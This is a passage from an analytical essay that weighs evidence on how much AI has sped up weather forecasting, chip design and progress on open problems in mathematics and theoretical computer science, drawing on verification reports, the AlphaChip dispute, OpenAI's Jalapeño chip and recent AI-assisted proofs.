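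The strongest counter-evidence concerns wind near the ground. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles' wind speed forecasts with measurements at 9,246 weather stations over 79 days in autumn 2025. The physics ensemble did better at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. AIFS was about 4 percent worse on a score that compares the whole spread of forecasts with the outcome, and about 3 percent worse on the error of the median forecast.

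They then corrected the forecasts statistically, using each station's previous 60 days of forecasts and measurements to fit four numbers that shift and stretch the ensemble to match what the station had recorded. If a station in a sheltered valley regularly has less wind than the nearest grid point, the correction lowers the forecast there. After the correction, the physics ensemble kept a statistically significant lead only for the first four days and on day 15. AIFS was slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but not by a statistically significant margin.

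Before the correction, both ensembles did worse than a baseline made from the last 50 wind measurements at each station. The correction therefore mattered more than the choice of model. It removes the kind of local error that a coarse grid produces, which is probably why it helped AIFS more. Weather services commonly correct forecasts this way before issuing them, so their users would notice little difference between the two systems' wind speed forecasts.

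Kocsis and Baran studied one variable over less than half a year, so their result does not contradict the gains in forecasting temperature, pressure and rain. It agrees with ECMWF's finding that its physics ensemble predicts wind at weather stations better than AIFS does. But ECMWF's technical advisers judged in October 2025 that AIFS was better at forecasting surface wind, especially over Europe and flat land. The ranking evidently depends on the stations and the season.

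### Hurricane tracks

The National Hurricane Center publishes an independent check on the new models each year. Its forecasters predict the position and strength of every storm up to five days ahead, then compare these forecasts and those of the main models with the storm's actual path. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) includes a learned hurricane model from Google DeepMind but not AIFS. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

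| Lead time | Google DeepMind | Official forecast | ECMWF physics model | US physics model | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 2 days | 41.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 4 days | 111.7 | 113.9 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |

Google DeepMind's three-day forecast was about as accurate as ECMWF's two-day physics forecast, a gain of nearly one day of lead time. At five days, the two models were equally accurate. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was also more accurate at five days, with an error of 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast and 136.1 for ECMWF's physics model.

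The official forecast is a harder test than any single physics model, because human forecasters weigh many models together. Google DeepMind's error at three days was 18 percent lower than the official forecast's. Cangialosi and colleagues say that official errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 percent over the past couple of decades. Over 20 years, that is nearly 7 percent a year, so an 18 percent reduction equals about three years of progress at that rate. The forecasters began using AI models during the 2025 season, so the official figures already include some of the benefit and the true gain may be larger.

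Hurricane forecasts were improving quickly without AI models. In 2024, the last season before AI guidance entered operations, official track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time (Cangialosi and Martinez 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). In 2025, Atlantic track errors were below the average of the previous five years but were not record lows. Eastern Pacific errors were the lowest on record from one to five days ahead, but the simple baseline also did better than usual that season, a sign that the storms were easier to predict.

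A storm's strength has been harder to predict than its track. According to Local 10, ECMWF's AIFS had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025 but no skill in predicting strength. It learned from coarse-grid records that make hurricanes look weaker than they are. Google DeepMind added historical measurements of storm strength to its training data. Its model's two-day wind speed error in the Atlantic was 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast and 24.3 for ECMWF's physics model. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind model's error was 11.5 knots, compared with 10.3 for the official forecast.

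One season includes few storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm are far from independent, so the 2026 results are useful additional evidence. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had lower track errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In October, Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis in which Google DeepMind's ensembles did best, followed by the AIFS ensemble and its new American counterpart. The physics ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, an error that could disrupt an evacuation.

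Coastal residents see the accuracy of track forecasts mainly through the "cone" on hurricane maps. The centre sizes the cone so that two thirds of its official forecast errors from the past five seasons would fall inside. The Atlantic cone shrank by up to 8 percent for 2026, but forecasters had AI models in only one of the five seasons used to size it. Most of any improvement from AI models will therefore appear in the cone over the next few years.

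### Dependence on physics

Learned weather models rely on data that physics models helped to produce, just as AlphaFold 2 relied on structures that laboratories had solved by experiment. Their main training set is ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ECMWF built it by running historical observations through data assimilation, in which a physics model fills the gaps between measurements consistently. According to Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, ERA5 cost about 83,000 times as much to produce as one high-resolution physics forecast, which is equivalent to 57 years of forecasting at four forecasts a day. The low cost of an AIFS forecast does not include the cost of producing ERA5.

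AIFS also depends on physics every time it runs, because it starts from the physics model's analysis. An upgrade to the physics model changed the soil moisture values in that analysis, which caused AIFS to begin predicting blobs of rain far from any real weather system in 2025, a fault that ECMWF staff called "rain pox". Wet soil is usually a result of rain, but the network had learned a false link from soil moisture to rain during training. The team corrected the soil values and retrained the network with less weight on them.

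A similar problem arose before the next upgrade, in May 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in near-ground air temperature rose by up to 20 percent when ECMWF started the first version of AIFS from the new analysis. ECMWF had to retrain AIFS on early data from the new system and release the retrained model and the new system on the same day. A physics upgrade is normally an improvement, but it can make a learned model worse until the model has been trained on enough examples of the new analysis.

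This dependence may not be permanent. ECMWF is developing a model that learns to predict future observations directly from past ones, without an analysis, and Pinnington shows that its errors shrank over successive versions in mid-2025. If it works well enough, forecasters could issue warnings sooner because they would not have to wait for data assimilation. The model could also use satellite measurements that are hard to represent in a physics model.

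### A single jump or faster progress

A gain of 5 to 10 years could mean that learned models raised accuracy once and that it will now improve at the old pace. It could also mean that meteorology now advances faster. To tell which, we need to know how much accuracy each version after the first adds.

| Upgrade | Date | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model, Cycle 48r1 | June 2023 | 1 to 3 percent better in the upper air |
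| Physics model, Cycle 49r1 | November 2024 | several percent better, the largest gain from one upgrade since 2011 |
| AIFS, test version to version 1.1 | 2025 | 4 to 6 percent better |
| AIFS, version 1.1 to version 2 | May 2026 | slightly worse on the usual error scores, with less blurring |

The figures come from different scores, so only large differences between them mean much. The first AIFS upgrade improved forecasts about as much as a very good upgrade of the physics model. Moldovan and colleagues traced most of the improvement in the upper air to additional training data. When they trained the new version on the old, smaller dataset, it scored about the same as its predecessor. They had moved the end of the main training period from 2020 to 2022 and increased the recent analyses used in the second stage from two years to seven. They can't keep adding data this quickly, because each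 year adds only one more year of weather to a record of more than 40 years.

Rain forecasts are the best evidence for faster progress. The test version of AIFS could predict negative rainfall, and it produced drizzle almost everywhere. The team added a final step that turns any negative value into zero during training, so the network could mark a place as dry by outputting any negative number. This change accounted for most of a gain of about one day of lead time on a standard rain score, roughly what the field used to achieve in a decade. A version retrained without the step did no better than the test version. But the change fixed a defect in the network's design, and there may be few such defects left that are as easy to fix.

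Version 2 brought no comparable jump. It advanced what AIFS can forecast but did not extend its lead on everyday weather. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) accepted slightly worse error scores in return for more realistic, less blurred weather, which they consider more useful. Temperature errors in the Arctic rose by as much as 30 percent when they compared forecasts with the analysis. The new version also predicts ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10 percent lower than the physics model's, and its skill in the stratosphere improved by three days.

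ECMWF's advisers noted in October 2025 that AIFS performed much like several other learned models, and that all of them had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. Some of that loss may be due to weather that was harder to predict or to changes in the analysis. The similar performance of different networks suggests that their shared training data and starting analysis now limit them more than their design does.

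Experiments that need little computing could still speed up research. Moldovan and colleagues tested their model on two forecasts for every day of 2023. At two and a half minutes each, those 730 forecasts would take about 30 hours on one graphics chip. But the team did not test each of their other changes separately, because retraining the network every time would have taken too much computing.

Forecasts have historically gained about a tenth of a day of lead time per year, and ordinary variation in the weather can hide a gain that small for several years. AIFS has been in operation for less than two years, so a faster trend cannot yet be ruled out. But the evidence so far fits a single jump better than a faster trend, with later upgrades about the same size as those physics models were already getting.

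## Chip design

Chip designers wait months to find out whether their work succeeded, because a factory has to make a chip before anyone can test the physical chip. Better chips could also speed up AI research, because AI runs on them. Google began using AI to lay out parts of its own AI chips in 2020, and in 2026 OpenAI credited its models with helping it design a chip in nine months.

### From specification to working chip

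| Stage | What happens | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power | exploring alternative designs |
| Logic design | They describe the chip's behaviour in a kind of programming language | writing and repairing code, shrinking arithmetic circuits |
| Verification | They check by simulation and mathematical proof that the code does what the specification asks | writing tests, tracing failures |
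| Physical layout | They turn the code into logic gates, place these on the chip and connect them with wires | placing the largest components |
| Tape-out | They send the finished layout to the factory | none |
| Fabrication | The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | scheduling, inspection |
| Testing | Engineers check the real chips and write software for them | choosing tests, writing software |

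The stages overlap, and a signal that arrives too late in the layout can force engineers to revise the code. Mistakes become expensive at tape-out, because a serious fault in the finished chip means correcting the design and paying for another round of fabrication, called a respin. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites 2021 industry figures that put fabrication at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips.

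### AlphaChip

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a calculating unit. A block can contain millions of logic gates and a few hundred larger components called macros, which are mostly memory arrays. Designers must decide where to place each macro. Placing macros far from the gates they serve requires long wires, which use more power and delay signals, but placing macros too close together leaves no room for the wires between them.

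In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, described a Google system that treats this task as a game. Google later named it AlphaChip. A neural network puts macros on a grid one at a time. When it has placed them all, a simple program spreads the gates around them, and the layout receives a score:

score = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density).

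Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density how tightly the components are packed. Training makes the network more likely to repeat moves that led to high scores. The score is a quick estimate because commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout. The team first trained the network for 48 hours on up to 20 blocks, mainly from Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It then trained the network for up to six more hours on each new block.

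Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable" on every key measure to those that human experts took months to produce. In their comparison of five TPU blocks, AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay on all five, took up less area on four, and used less power and shorter wires on three. But on three of the five, the total delay across all late signals was larger than in the human layouts, by 45 percent in one case and 73 percent in another.

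*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (a year later) and 25 in the next generation, Trillium (October 2022). Another seven went into a general-purpose Google processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. It also reports that AlphaChip sped up the TPU design cycle, but does not say by how much.

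### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other specialists in chip layout doubted the claims. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) objects that the six hours leave out the earlier training, and that Google published results for only five of its 20 blocks and released none of the blocks themselves. He adds that the score ignores signal delays, so any improvement in delays may come from the commercial software that finishes the layout, or from chance. The training time matters less to Google than to a company with a single block to place, because 48 hours spread over 25 blocks is about two hours each. The lack of data is a more serious problem because it prevents anyone outside Google from repeating the main comparison.

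In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, compared the code Google had released with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that shuffles components at random and keeps most changes that help and some that don't, to avoid getting stuck. Annealing scored better on four of six modern test cases, and human experts beat Google's code on the larger designs. Google's code took 32 hours to place the components of a small processor called Ariane, while a commercial tool from Cadence took three minutes.

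Goldie and colleagues replied in 2024 that this was not a test of their method. They said the San Diego team had skipped the earlier training on other blocks, used half as many graphics chips and a twentieth as many processes to generate practice layouts, and stopped training too early. The team's test cases also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google designs for 7 nanometres and below. Goldie and colleagues also described an internal study from 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how they had been made. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Licence terms forbid naming the tools or publishing the comparison in detail.

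The objections about training and computing power were reasonable, and the San Diego team tested them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised in late 2025). The team started from the trained network that Google had released in August 2024, generated practice data with about ten times as many processes as before, trained for longer and added 7-nanometre test cases. The table gives total wire length in metres and total delay in nanoseconds for three processors at 7 nanometres. Lower is better for both.

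| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 1.01 m, 105 ns | 8.88 m, 1,449 ns | 27.2 m, 629 ns | 36 to 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m, 141 ns | 7.27 m, 425 ns | 26.9 m, 941 ns | 10 to 11 hours |
| Cadence's tool | 0.84 m, 146 ns | 6.10 m, 240 ns | 23.3 m, 225 ns | 2 to 65 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.18 m, 82 ns | 6.52 m, 357 ns | 24.6 m, 193 ns | under 12 hours |

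AlphaChip beat annealing on delay for two of the three processors, but used more wire on all three. Cadence's tool beat AlphaChip on both measures for the two larger processors and took far less time. Google would need fewer hours than the table gives, because the San Diego machines trained AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's published run. Because Goldie and colleagues had objected that a commercial tool released years after their paper might have built on their work, Cheng and colleagues also ran the tool's 2019 version on Ariane and got similar results.

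Cheng and colleagues did not test a newer gate-placement program that Google now recommends, because they wanted to test the 2021 claims. Their 7-nanometre technology is an academic model of a factory process. They did find that Google's earlier training was useful, since without it AlphaChip could not learn to place a version of Ariane with 532 macros.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Kahng helped write RePlAce, a program the 2021 paper claimed to beat. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov works at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and did not disclose co-writing one of the studies the critique relies on. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million to use AI to design AI chips, VKTR reports. A Google engineer also suspected fraud but admitted to an investigator that they had no evidence of it. *Nature* reviewed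 the paper again and in 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction. A *Nature* commentary that had praised the work was retracted by its author, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Outsiders can now run Google's code and trained network on public designs and, with a licence for Cadence's software, repeat the San Diego tests. Nobody outside Google can check the TPU comparisons, the skill and effort of the human designers, or whether AlphaChip's layouts made the TPUs better than they would otherwise have been. Google did not provide results on public benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*.

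Google has used more AlphaChip layouts in each generation, which is good evidence that its engineers find them useful, because the company has little reason to accept worse chips for the sake of a research paper. This doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI placement methods on 20 circuits and found the finished designs unsatisfactory. Researchers usually judge such methods by quick estimates like AlphaChip's score, which often don't match the power, speed and area of the final design. In the San Diego tests, better scores were moderately correlated with shorter wires and almost uncorrelated with signal delay.

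### Faster verification

Since 2025, much of the attention has moved from layout to language models that write and check a chip's code. Among the companies that sell design software, Synopsys claims up to 50 times faster progress to verified code in one workflow, and Cadence claims up to 10 times higher productivity on some design and verification tasks. Cadence also reports cutting one checking loop from five weeks to under a day, a speedup of at least 35 times. Wang, who collects these figures, points out that the companies chose the baselines, staffing and amount of computing, and that none of the figures measures a whole project.

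Wang also breaks down a project from specification to a tested chip, using assumed shares of time for each stage, with 35 percent for verification. By the bottleneck formula, making verification 50 times faster would speed up this project by a factor of only 1/(0.65 + 0.35/50), or 1.52, because the other stages would take as long as before. If AI made specification, logic design, verification and layout all instant, the factor would be 3.3, because fabrication and testing take the remaining 30 percent.

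Faster checking is also less useful if the checks are weaker. Suppose a specification requires engineers to "preserve throughput" when they change a circuit. That could mean one item of data in every clock cycle, or the same average rate over a busy period. An AI agent that misreads this may make the same mistake in both the circuit and its tests, and the tests will pass. Wang therefore proposes measuring the time until an independent reviewer can accept a change, which includes the time spent finding such errors. No public record tracks this measure for comparable projects over the years, so nobody can say whether chip projects as a whole have become faster.

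### First-silicon success

The closest thing to an industry-wide measure is a survey that Siemens, another seller of design software, runs with Wilson Research Group. It asks engineers whether their chip achieved first-silicon success, meaning that it went into production without a respin. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the success rate fell from 14.4 percent in 2024 to 5 percent in 2026, while vendors were announcing their largest gains.

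The survey does not show that AI verification failed, because it records how projects turned out and cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, warns against naming any single cause for the fall. Chips now combine more processors, AI circuits and software, and must meet more safety and security requirements, so engineers have more to check. The fall might have been steeper without AI tools. Many chips in the 2026 survey must also have been designed before the newest tools existed. A fair test would compare projects that used AI for verification with similar projects that did not.

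A company can also choose to respin a chip that works. OpenAI sent a second version of its new chip to the factory, although the first worked, because it expected about 25 percent more performance per watt. If OpenAI puts the second version into production, a survey like this one would probably not count the chip as a first-silicon success.

Longer trends are even harder to interpret because Siemens recruited respondents differently for its 2024 and 2026 surveys than for those from 2007 to 2022. A new mix of companies, or of simple and complex chips, could change the success rate even if every team worked as before. The drop from 14.4 to 5 percent avoids that problem because both figures come from the newer surveys, but it still depends on what respondents chose to report.

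### Jalapeño

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models. They said it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the usual time from concept to tape-out as two to three years.

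The nine months and the two to three years are counted from different starting points. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out in November 2025. Nine months before tape-out was February 2025, when the team had been at work for more than half a year. Compared with two to three years, nine months is about 3 to 4 times faster, but 16 months is only 1.5 to 2.3 times faster. The 16-month count is the fairer comparison because the two to three years start at the concept.

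Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that how much the models had shortened the work "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. He said on the company's podcast that engineers took components people had already optimised and had the models search for further improvements. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports the claims that people would have needed weeks to find some of these improvements and that the improvements brought "massive area reductions".

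According to figures OpenAI gave Shan and colleagues, AI made the chip's matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, 10 percent smaller and another type of arithmetic unit 8 percent smaller. These are useful gains on an expensive chip, but "massive" overstates them. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI also helped engineers explore designs and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. But OpenAI has not said how many of the saved months came from AI. Shan and colleagues also credit the project's large budget, practical design choices and a very strong team, and Broadcom had long experience turning designs into working chips. Nobody can separate these causes without a similar project that didn't use AI.

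On three public models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt with its Jalapeño chip than with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison. They estimate that Jalapeño produces more text than Rubin for the same electricity and about the same amount per dollar.

### From better chips to better AI

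Mirhoseini and colleagues hoped in 2021 that AI would design better chips, which would in turn lead to better AI. OpenAI describes a related cycle, its "flywheel", in which efficient chips help it train and run better models, better models bring in more customers and revenue, and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. OpenAI says its models also help improve the hardware that will run future models. The speed of such a cycle depends on every step from designing a chip to using it in large numbers. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), Shan and colleagues, and OpenAI's own statements give these dates for Jalapeño.

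| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring and design work |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing the first chips |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in data centres |
| 2027, mostly late in the year | Planned volume production |
| 2029 | Target of 10 gigawatts of computing with OpenAI's chips |

OpenAI's chip takes about 41 months from the start of design to large numbers of chips, and 25 of those months come after tape-out. Even if AI had made the design instant, the whole process would have been only 1.6 times faster. If reaching tape-out would otherwise have taken the usual two to three years, the total would have been 49 to 61 months, so OpenAI's team was 1.2 to 1.5 times faster, counting all causes and not just AI.

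AI has done less for the steps after tape-out. Nvidia, Synopsys and the chipmaker TSMC report 40 to 60 times faster computation of the masks that print circuits onto wafers, though this too is the vendors' own figure. This calculation comes before production, but the wafers still take months to process. Wang cites an industry estimate that AI raises the output of some factory equipment by 3 to 5 percent.

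Fewer respins would help more, but success rates would have to rise a lot. Suppose each respin takes 20 weeks, about the longest fabrication time for an advanced chip, and better verification lets some projects avoid their only respin. Raising first-silicon success from 5 percent back to 14.4 percent would save the average project about two weeks, and raising it to 50 percent would save nine. Real savings could be larger, because many projects need several respins and each one also takes engineering time.

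Companies can shorten the gap between new chips by working on several at once. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its second generation was deep in development and its third was taking shape. But when the work overlaps, each chip does less to help design the next. The models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips, and the second generation will be well advanced before Jalapeño can supply much computing power. Google's tape-outs were 13 months apart from the v5e to the v5p and again from the v5p to Trillium, although AlphaChip laid out more blocks each time. This is weak evidence that AI saved no time, because the chips may have become harder to design.

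A takeoff driven by new hardware would have to wait for these steps, but AI can improve the software on existing chips much sooner. OpenAI used its models to get three open-weight language models, which anyone can download, running well on its Jalapeño chip within two months, although the original production plan had not included them. The AI-written code ran selected parts of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's output more than double in some settings in less than two weeks, with no change to the chip.

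## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians don't need physical facilities such as factories or clinics, and a computer can check their finished proofs. Much of their work concerns open problems, precise questions that nobody has answered yet. Theoretical computer scientists ask such questions about computing, such as how many steps a task requires. In the second half of 2026, people and AI systems settled more famous open problems than mathematicians did in the previous three decades.

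### The count of open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before the count, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

| Period | Problems resolved | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2025 | at most 31 | at most 0.9 |
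| Best earlier year | 4 | 4 |
| Six months to early December 2026 | 32 | 64 |

The recent annualized rate is 16 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the earlier average. It doubles a six-month count, which assumes that the next six months will go as well, but the 32 problems from the first six months are already eight times the total for the best earlier year.

Mathematicians can resolve a conjecture by proving it or by refuting it, for example with a counterexample, a single case where it fails. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, according to djbinder, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 78 of 372 or 21 percent, in the results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The count of AI results would be less impressive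 if most were counterexamples, because a computer can sometimes find one by searching, while a proof has to cover every case.

Counts of solved problems can depend heavily on whether they include partial solutions. OpenAI says its model fully solved 63 percent of those 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved.

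The choice of ranking matters less. ProofAtlas uses language models to compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important, rather than counting mentions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release contains apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 problems, or 18 percent in one day. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another approach, in which mathematicians sort problems into tiers of significance.

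Lists of well-known problems can also distort the rate at which problems were solved in the past. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* warns that people may remember recently solved conjectures more readily than others, and that very hard ones attract more notice. On a list ranked by mentions, a problem solved in 1995 may rank too low because it had less time to collect mentions as an open question. That would make past progress look slower than it was, though hardly by a factor of 16.

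### Why mathematics moved first

A mathematician can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core accepts the proof, however long it is, only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's Claude models. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the formal proof at one line a second without a break would take 197 days.

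Materials scientists had no check like Lean, so chemists needed months to assess A-Lab's claims. Lean removes most of that work, but a proof can pass Lean and still prove the wrong statement, so someone must confirm that the Lean version of a problem matches the original. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet compared those statements with the original problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

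Failed attempts also cost very little. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or roughly 9 percent. A similar share of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, but each failure there can take years. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

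Outsiders can also use AI to attempt open problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes a method of pasting a link to a problem into a public chatbot, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agent and uses a proof checker to determine which solutions to accept. Only 1,939 of the problems have been stated in Lean so far, so someone must translate the other 97 percent or so before the checker can verify an answer.

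In the bottleneck formula, the share *s* of a proof project that AI can speed up is close to 1, because all the work between the question and the checked proof is thinking, calculating and writing.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of a group of on/off switches satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 10 switches have about 1,000 and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

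Computer scientists had found shortcuts that avoid trying every setting, but all of them still took time that grew exponentially with the number of switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this growth is unavoidable, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. Under ETH, any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n switches in the worst case, where c is some fixed number above zero. A method whose exponent grows more slowly than n would refute it. For example, the exponent could be n/10 for a thousand switches and n/20 for a million, as long as the fraction kept shrinking towards zero.

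On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a method that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, which contradicts the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a method that also counts how many settings of the variables satisfy the formula. An internal Claude model discovered it, and Anthropic has a Lean version of the result. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed ETH or a stronger version of it, so they now rest on a false assumption. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

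People did most of their work on the OpenAI result after the discovery. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding, checking and presenting it. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the result refuted. OpenAI did not pay the group or ask for confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. The group also plans a proof that people can follow in full, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

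### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is a basic calculation in graphics, physics simulations and AI. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns computes n² entries with n multiplications each, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Over the following decades researchers lowered it to just under 2.372, and many expected the limit to be 2.

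*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a proof from the October release that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a trillion steps with the textbook method, about 3 billion with an exponent of 2.372, and 1 billion with an exponent of 9/4.

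### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had proved many results that assumed nobody could lower either exponent.

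The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains a draft written two years earlier on why experts believed that 3SUM could not be solved much faster than known methods allowed. The main reason was that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed. The evidence that P does not equal NP is better, because a fast method for one hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others, while 3SUM has only 15 to 20 equivalent problems.

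In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude had found. The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of an N×D matrix and a D×N matrix, where N is much larger than D and at most N²/√D of the N² entries are needed. Computing these entries one at a time takes N²√D steps, and the best known way of computing the whole product takes slightly more than N². Claude took a method that Don Coppersmith had published in 1982 and left out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. The resulting algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

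Earlier researchers had shown how to reduce 3SUM and APSP to a matrix problem of this kind, as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. Because of the same reductions, a faster algorithm for the matrix problem also gives faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems.

Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT then simplified and strengthened Claude's proof. Their version does not rely on random choices, as Claude's did. They also extended the method to a harder problem and connected it to earlier work that Claude had not cited. Claude then checked the main results in Lean.

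The two had tried this approach with other formulas before 2026 and failed. A student of Vassilevska Williams had written up some of these attempts in March 2023, and the notes had gone unused since. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave the notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper of related conjectures to two publicly available Claude models. In one run each, the models refuted the conjectures in 20 and 27 minutes and, given a second prompt, produced the key algorithm within an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

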